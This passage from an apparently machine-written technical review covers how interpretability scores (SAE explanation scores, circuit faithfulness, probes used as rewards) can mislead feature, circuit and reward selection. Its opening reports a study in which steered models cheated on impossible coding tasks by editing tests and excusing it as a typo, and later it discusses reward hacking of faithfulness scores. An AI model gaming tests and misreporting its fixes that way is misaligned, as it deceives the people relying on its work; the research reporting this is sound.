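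A direction can also change how often a model cheats without representing the grader. *Breaking Bad* (2026) studied a direction for how badly a task is going. On one impossible coding task, adding this direction raised the rate of cheating from 41% to 75% at a strength of 0.125, and to 87% at 0.25. At these strengths, it mainly changed how long the model kept trying honest fixes, and the model still cheated in the same way, by editing the test and giving an excuse such as a typo. The vectors that Meek and colleagues fitted to reduce hacking could also work through a mechanism unrelated to graders.

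On another task, where the unsteered model cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the direction more strongly steadily reduced cheating. Above a strength of 0.25, however, steering began to impair the model and could leave it unable to recognise that it had failed.

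## Sparse-autoencoder features chosen by activation or explanation scores

An SAE has too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers rank them by how strongly they activate on certain texts or by how well a language model can describe them. Both rankings depend on what activates a feature and don't measure how turning it up changes the model's output.

### Computing an explanation score

The usual measure of how describable a feature is is its automated interpretability score. One language model describes the feature from examples, and then a language model that sees only the description predicts where the feature will fire. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

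*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A program runs a large sample of text through the model and the SAE and records the feature's activation on every token. It then extracts 29 windows of 21 tokens each: twelve around the feature's highest activations, seven from its weaker activations, and ten from random places. A token counts as active if the feature's value there exceeds 1% of its highest activation.

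The describing model sees 15 of these windows, all from the peaks and weaker activations, with the active tokens marked. It writes a short description. The predicting model gets this description and the other 14 windows (two peaks, two weaker activations and the ten random ones), shuffled and unmarked, and lists those in which it expects the feature to be active. The score is its accuracy over these M = 14 windows:

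score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

Here yₘ is 1 if the feature is active anywhere in window m and 0 otherwise, ŷₘ is the prediction, and the bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a feature fires on the letters "cat" in any word, but the first 15 windows happen to be about pets, so the description reads "mentions of pet cats". Four of the 14 test windows contain the letters. Two are about pets, one is about a copycat crime and one is about a catalytic converter. The predicting model picks only the two about pets. It is right about those and the ten random windows, so the description scores 12/14, or 0.86, despite missing what the feature does. Predicting that the feature never fires would have scored 10/14, or 0.71.

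An overly broad description can lose even fewer marks. If a feature responds only to pet cats and its description says "animals", the predicting model will pick all four active windows. The description loses marks only if one of the ten random windows mentions another animal. The test doesn't deliberately include near misses, so it can't reliably distinguish a precise description from a vague one.

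A score based on only 14 windows also depends heavily on luck. If the windows are independent, a description that is correct on 85% of windows in the long run will get all 14 right about 10% of the time, so a thousand such descriptions would produce about a hundred perfect scores.

### Scores from untrained models

Researchers often take a high score as a sign that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on models that had learned little or nothing. They used open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In another, they randomised everything except the embeddings, the vectors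 that represent each token where it enters and leaves the model. A third version used Pythia's weights from before training.

They also needed a case where the score should fail, so they ran the trained model on noise in place of its token embeddings. They drew new noise every time a token occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored them by "fuzzing", in which a language model receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts from a feature's description whether the marks are in the right places. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised versions differed more in small models, where the randomised ones scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result from one-layer models, in which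 the scores separated trained networks from random ones.

The scores were accurate for what they measure. A randomised network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on that one word, and a language model can describe it accurately. To test for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew towards the later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not grow in this way.

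A researcher who picks the highest-scoring features to find learned computation may therefore be selecting for simplicity instead. Heap and colleagues did not test selection itself. They compared averages within a single model family, so their result doesn't show that any particular high-scoring feature of a trained model is trivial, but it does mean that the score alone can't rule that out.

### Rankings that change on a second run

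In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that a feature's score also depends on choices unrelated to the feature. They aimed to score about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and repeated the scoring, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score and about 0 if the scores from the first run don't predict those from the second.

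The table gives the reliability of detection and simulation scores, with Pythia first and Apertus second. In detection, a language model picks out the passages that activate the feature, much as in the 14-window test. In simulation, it predicts the feature's activity token by token.

| What changed between runs | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating passages | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 |
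| Collection of texts | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 |

Rewording a description had little effect on the agreement, but drawing new random passages from the same collection nearly eliminated it. If detection scores follow a bell curve, the best of 250 features will score about 2.8 standard deviations above average. With a reliability of 0.18, it will score only about 0.5 standard deviations above average on the next draw.

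As a result, the top ten features from different draws overlapped about as little as two random sets of ten from 250, which would share 0.4 features on average. This held for detection, simulation and a third score. The averages that papers usually report don't reflect any of this. Mean detection scores for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four very different collections of text.

In Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Pipeline choices together accounted for more variation than the type of SAE for all four scores in both models. The study used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, so the exact shares may differ in other setups. Some disagreement between collections is legitimate, since a feature for program code should look different on Wikipedia, but that can't explain disagreement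 between draws from the same collection.

Fuzzing, the method behind Heap and colleagues' main result, had low reliability under all four changes. This affects their comparison of averages less than it would affect a ranking of single features. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend rescoring with new passages before trusting a ranking. That would reveal an unstable ranking, but not a consistent preference for single-word features.

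### Explanation and activation scores as guides to steering

SAEs whose features are easier to describe steer somewhat better. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models, averaged the explanation scores of 100 features from each SAE, and steered with the same features. GPT-4o-mini rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of the usual criteria of concept, relevance and fluency. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the score zero.

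The Kendall's τ between how describable an SAE was and how well it steered was 0.298. This is the share of SAE pairs in which the more describable one steered better, minus the share in which it steered worse. Ignoring ties, the more describable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and there was no clear correlation among those with 520 or more.

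This modest link between explanation and steering scores may come partly from how steering was tested. The judge checked for the concept named in the feature's automatic description. If a feature makes the model write in French but its description says "French cooking", both scores will be low, because the description is wrong and the judge will be checking for food. Wrong descriptions could therefore make the two scores correlate even if how well a feature can be described has no bearing on how well it steers. The comparison is also between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the most describable features within one SAE steer best. Researchers usually have to choose between features within one SAE.

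Another common approach ranks features without using their descriptions, by how differently they respond to examples with and without the desired behaviour. Researchers then steer with the top 100 or more features at once. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested four such rankings on two models in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. The success rate rose at first as they added more features from the ranking, then levelled off or fell.

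They also kept the top 50 features and drew the other 50 at random from the next hundred in the ranking. Some of the 32 sets drawn this way steered better than the original top 100. That would happen if the ranking carried little information beyond the first 50 places, and the best of 32 draws is also partly luck, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the ranking than for any particular replacement.

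Liu and colleagues suspect that the rankings miss useful features because an SAE often splits one concept into several similar features, only some of which respond strongly. They therefore add features that point in nearly the same direction as the top-ranked ones. This raised success rates by anywhere from almost zero to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the task and the ranking. The method still selects features by their activations and directions, without testing what each feature does to the output.

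### Agents that search for features

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents choose the feature. In each of 20 tasks, an agent received a concept, such as weather forecasts or Latin, and had to find the one feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Ten agents each attempted every task three times.

The agents wrote their own test texts and sent them to a tool, which returned either the most active features or the activations and ranks of named candidates. The tool could not steer the model. The benchmark measured how a feature affected the model's output only after an agent had submitted it as its choice.

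Two of the benchmark's scores matter most here:

selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2A − 1)

steering = 100 × max(0, (T − T₀)/4)

A is the probability that the feature responds more strongly to a text that shows the concept than to a control text, with ties counting half. Many control texts are related to the concept but don't show it, such as an English sentence about Portuguese grammar. T is GPT-4o's average rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the concept appears in the steered output. T₀ is the same rating without steering or with a random direction of equal length, whichever is higher. A third score compares the feature's rank among all 131,072 features with the rank of the benchmark's "expert" reference feature.

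| Score | Best agent | Expert feature |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 98.92 |
| Steering | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 57.75 |
| Rank | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 by definition |

The best agents' features were nearly as good as the expert features at distinguishing the concept from its controls, but they had only slightly more than half the effect on the output. On the judge's four-point scale, the best agent's features raised the score by about 1.3 points, while the expert features raised it by about 2.3.

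Choosing features by activation can't fully explain why the agents' features steered worse than the expert features, because researchers chose most of the expert features that way too. A few, including the one for cats, came from public steering presets. For the rest, researchers retrieved candidates with 12 texts and confirmed them on 20 more. Those 20 texts later became the evaluation set, which gives the expert features an unfair advantage in selectivity but no obvious advantage in steering. Activations can evidently lead to features that steer well, so part of the gap must come from how the agents searched.

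Claude Opus 5, for instance, chose the expert feature in 25 of its 60 attempts. In another 27, it measured the expert feature directly and then chose a different one. Across the 13 tasks on which every agent chose a feature other than the expert one at least once, these other features had average steering scores between 10 and 20.

### Faulty measurements and misread ones

An agent can select a poor feature because its measurements favoured that feature, or because it misread measurements that supported a different one. A better score would fix only the first problem.

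In the cat task, activation on a sentence about a cat was a misleading measure. On a sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill, the most active feature in the dictionary reached 32.92 and the expert feature reached 30.96. Claude Opus 5 then tested both on "Copycat killer", where the first feature rose to 44.00 and the expert feature fell to 1.27, and on "Catalytic converter", where they reached 24.54 and zero, respectively. It rejected the first feature and submitted the expert feature.

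Tan and colleagues conclude that the rejected feature detects the letters "cat", but their records suggest it responds more broadly. In the Portuguese task, on the same layer of Gemma, Kimi K3 rejected a feature with the same index number because it reached 35.33 on an English text about a trip to the market and 39.75 on the Spanish version. Neither text contains those letters. If the two tasks shared a dictionary, as the benchmark's design implies, the feature fires on many kinds of text. Opus 5 was right to reject it, but its test words could not show what the feature represents.

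In the clinical task, an agent misread a good test. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for patients' symptoms. Its controls covered hospital scheduling, drug chemistry and a customer complaint, along with a symptom-free patient history about a married accountant who drinks occasionally and has no allergies. Its preferred feature reached 70.25 on that history, a strong sign that the feature responds to the format of clinical notes. GLM-5.2 dismissed the response as negligible and submitted the feature. When Gemma was steered with the feature during the benchmark and asked for a two-sentence self-introduction, it said it was a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes.

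Both problems appear in the Portuguese task, where four agents made four different choices.

| Agent | Selectivity | Rank | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (expert feature) | 100 | 100 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 4.0 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.7 | 30.8 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

Opus 5 had translated one passage into three languages. The feature it submitted reached 3.81 on the Portuguese version and 4.50 on the English one, so Opus 5's own test had already shown that the feature was not specific to Portuguese.

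Sol's result shows a flaw in the rank score. Its feature separated Portuguese from every control and steered slightly better than the expert feature, but it fires weakly, and hundreds of other features are more active on the same texts. Its average rank was 642.6, compared with 13 for the expert feature. Its rank score was therefore 200 × 13/(642.6 + 13), or about 4. A search that sorted candidates by activation would have placed the best steering feature of the four far down the list. Sol found it only after extending its search from the top 80 features to the top 500.

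Selectivity was a much better guide to steering in this task. Four more agents submitted two other features that also had steering scores of zero. Based on the published activations, the selectivity of these features was roughly 40 and 46, so all the features that failed to steer were also poor at recognising Portuguese. The agents missed this because their own texts were too few or too similar. One of the two features responded strongly to a passage about Sunday mornings and not at all to a request for a restaurant table.

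A simple rule that discards any feature responding more to a control than to the target would have caught Opus 5's error, but it would also have discarded the expert feature. In Sol's test, that feature reached 20.96 on a Portuguese passage and 33.67 on an English paragraph about the Portuguese language. Adding this paragraph to the benchmark's 12 controls would cut the expert feature's selectivity from 100 to about 85. By this test, the feature responds to Portuguese as a topic as well as a language, yet turning it up makes the model write fluent Portuguese.

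### Choosing features by their effect on outputs

The direct remedy is to turn each feature up and see what changes. Wang and colleagues credit Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) with showing that SAE steering works well when researchers choose features by their causal effect on the model's output, and with proposing an "output score" to find such features.

Wang and colleagues' own rule is cheaper than reading steered text. They give the model the words "From my experience," and record the probability p of its most likely next token. Then they amplify one feature by a factor of ten, with all the others at zero, and record the highest probability again as p′. The feature's score is

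ΔC = ln p − ln p′

ΔC is −0.69 if the feature raises the highest probability from 0.4 to 0.8, and 1.39 if the feature lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1. Wang and colleagues choose features with a large ΔC in either direction as candidates and group them into sets of various sizes. They run the steering test on each set and keep the best set for each SAE. The table shows the resulting steering scores, out of a maximum of 2.

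| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Best by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Best by ΔC | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both rules clearly beat no selection. The advantage of ΔC over the output score is less certain. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.5%, but the gains calculated from the scores in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%. Because they picked the best set by its steering score, the winning scores also partly reflect luck, especially where a set has only one or two features.

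They also report that interpretability no longer predicts success after this selection (τ = −0.07). But that figure relates interpretability to each SAE's percentage gain, not its final steering score. An SAE that starts with a high score has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the features that steer best.

Ranking by ΔC rejects features that barely affect the next token, even if they fire reliably on a concept. It also doesn't use feature descriptions, so a wrong description can't affect the ranking. But ΔC measures only the size of a change, not its content. A feature that replaces the most likely word with another that is just as likely scores zero, while a feature that makes the model repeat a single token may score very highly. Some of the failed Portuguese features did change Gemma's output. One produced stray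 apostrophes and turned a four-line poem into twelve repetitive lines, still in English.

Something else has to check whether the change is the right one, and Wang and colleagues use the LLM judge for this. The judge's own biases then affect which features are chosen. So does the automatic description, because it tells the judge what concept to look for. The feature that makes a model write French would pass the ΔC stage and then fail the judge's check because it is labelled "cooking".

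An output grader can also miss a fault that activations reveal. GLM-5.2's clinical feature made Gemma's imaginary patient complain of breathlessness on exertion, and the judge's instructions count a specific complaint like this as strong evidence of the concept. But clinical notes usually contain symptoms, so the judge cannot tell from the steered text whether the feature represents symptoms or clinical notes. The feature's activations on the healthy accountant's history did distinguish the two.

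SAEScientist-Bench's steering score has another gap, because the judge's flags for broken or repetitive outputs don't lower it. For property listings, Kimi K3 chose a feature with a steering effect of 94.4, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 preferred one with 90.0. The judge flagged 52.5% of the outputs from Kimi K3's feature, compared with 32.5% of those from the other feature.

To prevent this, the benchmark tests each steering strength on five separate prompts and requires intact text from all five. A feature that spoils 52.5% of its outputs would pass this test only about 2% of the time at any one strength, so the test's standard was probably looser than the judge's. The agents never saw any steering results. If their tool had returned the steering score, they would have had a reason to prefer the feature that broke more of the text.

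## Circuits chosen by faithfulness scores

A circuit keeps only some of the edges between a model's components. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts about 32,000 edges among the 144 attention heads (which move information between tokens) and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 Small. That makes far too many possible circuits to test all of them, so a search program removes edges step by step, using a score to choose which ones.

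The usual score is faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour without the remaining edges. But the circuit's components still take input from those edges, so researchers have to choose a value to put there, and the score depends on that choice.

### What replaces the rest of the model

Replacing the values on the excluded edges is called ablation. Zero ablation replaces them with zeros, mean ablation with each edge's average value over a set of similar prompts, and resample ablation with each edge's value on one other prompt, often a copy of the original with a crucial word changed.

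Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model favours the right answer, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, or 100%, and one that adds nothing scores 0.

Suppose a model is completing "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave the milk to", and m is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "the". Edge P makes the next word a name. It adds 6 to m on this prompt and 5 on average across similar prompts, which also end in a name. Edge Q picks Mary over John. It adds 4 to m on this prompt and 0 on average. In the full model, m is 10.

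| Circuit | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| P only | (6 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 60% | (6 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 20% |
| Q only | (4 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 40% | (9 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 80% |

Neither ranking is wrong. Zero ablation removes the information that a name comes next, so a good circuit has to supply it. Mean ablation leaves most of that information in place, because it hardly varies between prompts, so a circuit scores well mainly by telling the names apart. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, draw the same distinction for this task, known as indirect object identification. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if it should take that decision as given.

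Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Resample ablation doesn't change this edge, so a correct circuit can leave it out, but under zero ablation the circuit fails without it. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zero ablation, so three search methods based on resample ablation seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues used the resample definition instead, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

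### How far the scores move

Kevin Wang and colleagues manually found a circuit for the names task in GPT-2 Small. It recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. They used mean ablation on whole components at particular token positions.

Miller and colleagues varied these choices. Ablating individual edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially, and the version closest to the circuit's own description gave a median score well above 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. Scores for two other published circuits, one for completing Python documentation and one for recalling facts about athletes, were similarly sensitive to these choices.

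Part of this variation comes from how researchers average the results. Suppose the full model's preference is 10 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and the circuit's is 9 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 99.9%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 90% and 10,000%, gives 5,045%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) concludes that extreme scores on prompts where the full model has little preference are an artefact of the metric and don't indicate a major defect in the circuit.

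Miller and colleagues warn that a different method might have led the original researchers to a different circuit, and that this matters particularly for algorithms that optimise faithfulness. In their tests on trained language models, however, they scored circuits that other researchers had already found. The results show that faithfulness scores are unstable, but not which circuits a search guided by those scores would select.

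### Different circuits for one mechanism

A search can return different circuits even when the ablation method stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC, a program that removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token. If "A B C D" appears early in the prompt and "A B C" appears again at the end, the model should write "D". They made four versions of the task with tokens from different frequency bands, and a fifth with a mixture. Three runs per version and model gave 75 circuits.

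All 75 circuits did well on two tests. Each outperformed 100 random edge sets of the same size, and removing it from the full model cut accuracy to almost zero. But in the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency band shared only 39% of their combined edges, and two circuits for different bands shared 37%.

Makou and colleagues tested whether these differences mean that the model copies rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. They started with the edges shared by all five versions and added those found for only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other versions 81–97% as much as on their own version. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five versions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

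Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Circuits with different edges therefore do not necessarily have different mechanisms, and researchers should not treat a single circuit as the unique explanation of a behaviour.

Their method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by using a memorised table, depending on a cue, and confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. But the frequency-band result applies only to edges, and the model could still use the same edge differently at different token positions.

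The extra edges look more like noise than an inherited flaw. A consistent error in the score should add many of the same edges in each run, but only 1–2% of the edges found for a single band appeared in all three runs.

One small effect did depend on the ablation method. Under resample ablation, which ACDC had used to find the circuits, band-specific edges helped their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the others. Under zero ablation, this advantage was at most 1.2 points, and it reversed in two models. Makou and colleagues attribute the original advantage to resampling, which would make it a minor inherited flaw. But zero ablation also reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to appear.

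Scoring whole components causes a more serious problem. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any one of them. In the largest model, the edges shared by all five versions had an accuracy of about 12% by themselves, but about 97% when scored this way. A search guided by the more lenient score could select a circuit whose own edges account for little of the model's performance.

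Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found similar instability when they repeatedly resampled the data used to find a circuit. The average overlap was 0.561, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In one Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges with only three in common, yet they disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, respectively.

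Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks a guarantee that a circuit will not change under limited changes to the dataset. Both approaches help rule out chance results, but a score that always rated the same wrong edge highly would still produce a very stable circuit.

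### Tests on held-out data

*MIB* scores circuits on a private test set. For the names task, this set contains names and objects absent from the public data, so a circuit can't score well by fitting particular names. However, the private test uses resample ablation, the same method many of the searches use.

Mueller and colleagues compared circuits found by the same edge-ranking method using different ablations. On the names task in GPT-2, the circuits' average distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.03 with resample ablation and 0.29 with mean ablation, where 0 is best. They expected this, because the search with resample ablation was more like the test.

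The order was reversed in a model trained to contain a known circuit for the names task. A true edge ranked above a false one 78% of the time with mean ablation and 73% with resample ablation. The difference is small and comes from a single model, but it suggests that the ablation method with the best benchmark score may not be the best at finding the true circuit.

The benchmark also shows how the choice of metric changes the selected circuit. One of its metrics averages f over circuits of many sizes, and higher is always better. The other averages the distance between f and 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a common method scored 3.20 on the first metric and 0.04 on the second, for the names task in Gemma 2 2B. The same circuits can't have produced both scores, because if f averages 3.20, its average distance from 1 is at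 least 2.20. The method must have selected different edges for each metric.

The circuits behind the 3.20 score therefore favoured the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model did, relative to the ablated baseline. This is acceptable for the metric's intended purpose of finding components that improve performance. It would be a flaw in a circuit meant to explain the model's normal behaviour, much like the exaggerated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found in directions trained to maximise an effect.

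### When sensitivity becomes an inherited flaw

Sensitivity to the ablation method does not by itself show that a circuit has inherited a flaw, because different ablations may test for different things, as they do for edges P and Q. A circuit inherits a flaw only if the search chose it over a better one because of something the score wrongly rewards.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly. They suspected that circuits score higher on faithfulness if they happen to work well with the replacement values. These values can give a component inputs it would never receive in normal use, and extremal Goodhart effects are a risk on such inputs.

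They compared pairs of equally large circuits on 14 tasks. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by how close its output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts. They then ran each circuit on 100 new prompts and measured how often it gave the full model's answer (or, for one task about dates, a valid year). They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

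Resample ablation misranked 13–24% of pairs among circuits found by four search methods on four language-model tasks. The average loss in these cases was only about one or two prompts in 100, so many of these pairs may have been near-ties. Zero ablation misranked 38–44% of pairs, and for one search method the average loss was nearly 12 prompts in 100. Among edited versions of a published circuit for the date task, the misranking rate was 4.4% with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation.

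Geng and colleagues always used resample ablation to measure performance on the new prompts, so a high misranking rate for zero ablation may mean only that scores from the two ablations measure different things. The 13–24% rates are better evidence of a flaw because they come from comparisons that used resample ablation throughout, but the losses in those comparisons were small.

To test the cause of these errors, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's values on some of the excluded edges, without changing the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose the edges and on new ones. This is good evidence that the replacement values contributed to the errors. But the researchers made up to 50 attempts per pair, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often the same procedure would overturn a correct ranking.

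*MechRL* provides some evidence against a strong effect. Khadka trained an agent by reinforcement learning to remove edges from GPT-2 Small while keeping faithfulness high, and recognised that a circuit could score highly through reward hacking. The agent's circuits passed three checks. Removing the circuits eliminated the behaviour, random circuits of the same size failed, and on six new tasks the agent's circuits contained all or nearly all of the components earlier researchers had identified.

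The first two checks used the same faithfulness score as the reward, so they could not expose a flaw in that score. The third was more independent but did not penalise unnecessary edges. For gendered pronouns, the agent's circuit contained all seven known components but had 628 edges, while ACDC found a circuit with 67 edges and only slightly lower faithfulness.

Stronger evidence would come from models whose true circuits are known. Researchers could run the same search with each ablation method, score every resulting circuit under every method, and count the false edges. If circuits inherit the score's flaws, each search should repeatedly select false edges that raise the score under its own ablation method, and select them more often than a search using a different method does.

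## Probes and features used as rewards

Researchers can also use a probe or an SAE feature as a grader. They score a model's outputs with it, then train the model on the scores or keep only the outputs that score best. An error in the original labels can then pass into the probe or feature, and from there into the trained model or the selected outputs.

Suppose a language model labels thousands of statements as true or false, and researchers train a probe to predict the labels from activations. The labeller accepts false claims that many websites repeat, and the probe learns to accept them too. The probe also favours statements containing an exact date, an error that didn't come from the labeller. A model trained with the probe's scores as its reward may learn both to repeat common false claims and to include exact dates.

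In the earlier score equation's terms, the labeller's score is V + S and the probe's is V + S + T, where V is accuracy, S is popularity on the web and T is the use of exact dates. If the three are independent and vary equally, an output with a probe score of 3 has an expected value of 1 for each. The labeller would score that output 2 on average, and a grader with neither bias would score it 1. Rechecking with the original labeller therefore reveals the error the probe added by rewarding exact dates, but not the bias towards popularity that it learned from the labeller.

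### How Goodfire turned probes into a reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied this chain to hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. They used probes mainly to reduce cost. They estimate that grading the first 300 steps of training with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost at least $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

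The labels came from Gemini. Gemma answered about 21,000 factual questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law, four times each. Gemini extracted every checkable claim, about 65 per answer, and searched the web to decide whether each was supported. It checked every claim twice and left it undecided if the two results differed. Of nearly five million claims, Gemini labeled 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported.

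Gemma then had to stand by, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

The researchers trained four probes on these labels. One finds the claims in a text, one estimates whether a claim is a hallucination, one scores corrections and one scores retractions. All four read Gemma's activations at layer 20, and two also use layer 30. The probes are small networks that can combine information from many tokens, so they are more flexible than a probe that measures position along a single direction.

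Reinforcement learning uses two copies of Gemma, a student that is trained and a frozen copy. The student answers questions. The frozen copy processes the student's text, and the first two probes use its activations to flag likely hallucinations. The student then writes a group of 32 responses to each flagged claim, which the other two probes score from the frozen copy's activations. Training makes the student more likely to write responses that score above their group's average.

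The reward also depends on a few checks by the frozen copy, which acts as an LLM judge of style and content.

| Student's response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Too vague, or mentions the checking process | 0 |
| Stands by the claim | 0 |
| Corrects the claim | Probe's score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Retracts the claim | Probe's score minus λ, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, then multiplied by 0.65 |

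A correction that the judge rates as not specific enough can earn at most 0.65. When λ is at its starting value of zero, a probe score of 0.8 earns 0.8 for a correction but only 0.52 for a retraction. The researchers set these terms because retracting is easier than correcting, and λ rises whenever retractions exceed 40% of the student's responses.

The student did learn the easier option, retracting hallucinations, before it learned to fix them. After 60 steps, it successfully retracted 50% of the hallucinations that the probes caught and fixed fewer than 3%. When training ended after 360 steps, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

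In use, the probes read the student's own activations, so the frozen copy is no longer needed. When the probes flag a claim, the student writes 32 candidate responses. Of the candidates that take the most common action, the one with the highest probe score for that action goes into the answer, and the student continues writing from there.

### What the 58% reduction includes

On 999 test questions, the whole system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. The counts below are averages over the three repeats in the paper's full results.

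| System | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 |
| Trained Gemma without the probes | 15.8 |
| Trained Gemma with responses inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, after crediting successful responses and deducting damage to true claims | 7.4 |

Training alone therefore reduced hallucinations by 10%. Inserting the responses reduced them by another 35 percentage points, because the student made fewer errors in the text that followed. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, suggests that correcting an early error prevents later claims from building on it. The answers became slightly less detailed, with about 59 claims each instead of 64.

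The same probes reduced hallucinations by 31% when the researchers attached them to the original Gemma and inserted its responses. Training raised the reduction to about 57%, and choosing among 32 responses added one to two percentage points. So most of the benefit of training appears only when the probes are running.

Gemini graded the final answers with the same prompts and tools it had used to label the training data. Its grades are good evidence that the student did not simply exploit the probes' errors, because Gemini judged the text with web searches and had no access to activations. The grades can't show whether the student inherited Gemini's errors. Meek and colleagues' evaluation has the same limitation, because they used GLM-5 both to label and to grade.

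Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the pipeline makes most labels consistent by construction. They checked more than 500 random examples by hand, using their own web searches, but don't report an error rate. Even a low error rate would not be conclusive, because training could have made a rare mistake more common in the student's answers than in a random sample of the labels.

The quality of the grader mattered. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers trained Gemma on its own 1-to-10 ratings of its responses, and it hallucinated more. They attribute this to the judge's poor ability to tell good responses from bad ones, though they did not repeat the experiment with the final method.

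Using the two graders to select responses gave a similar ranking. When the original Gemma wrote one response to each hallucination the probes caught, it successfully handled 17% of them. Choosing from 256 responses to each raised the success rate to 34% with the probes' scores and 22% with Gemma's ratings. The rate under the probes' scores was still rising at 256 responses, with no sign of the reversal that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. Part of the rise under both graders may come from the majority vote on which action to take.

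### True claims that the student gave up

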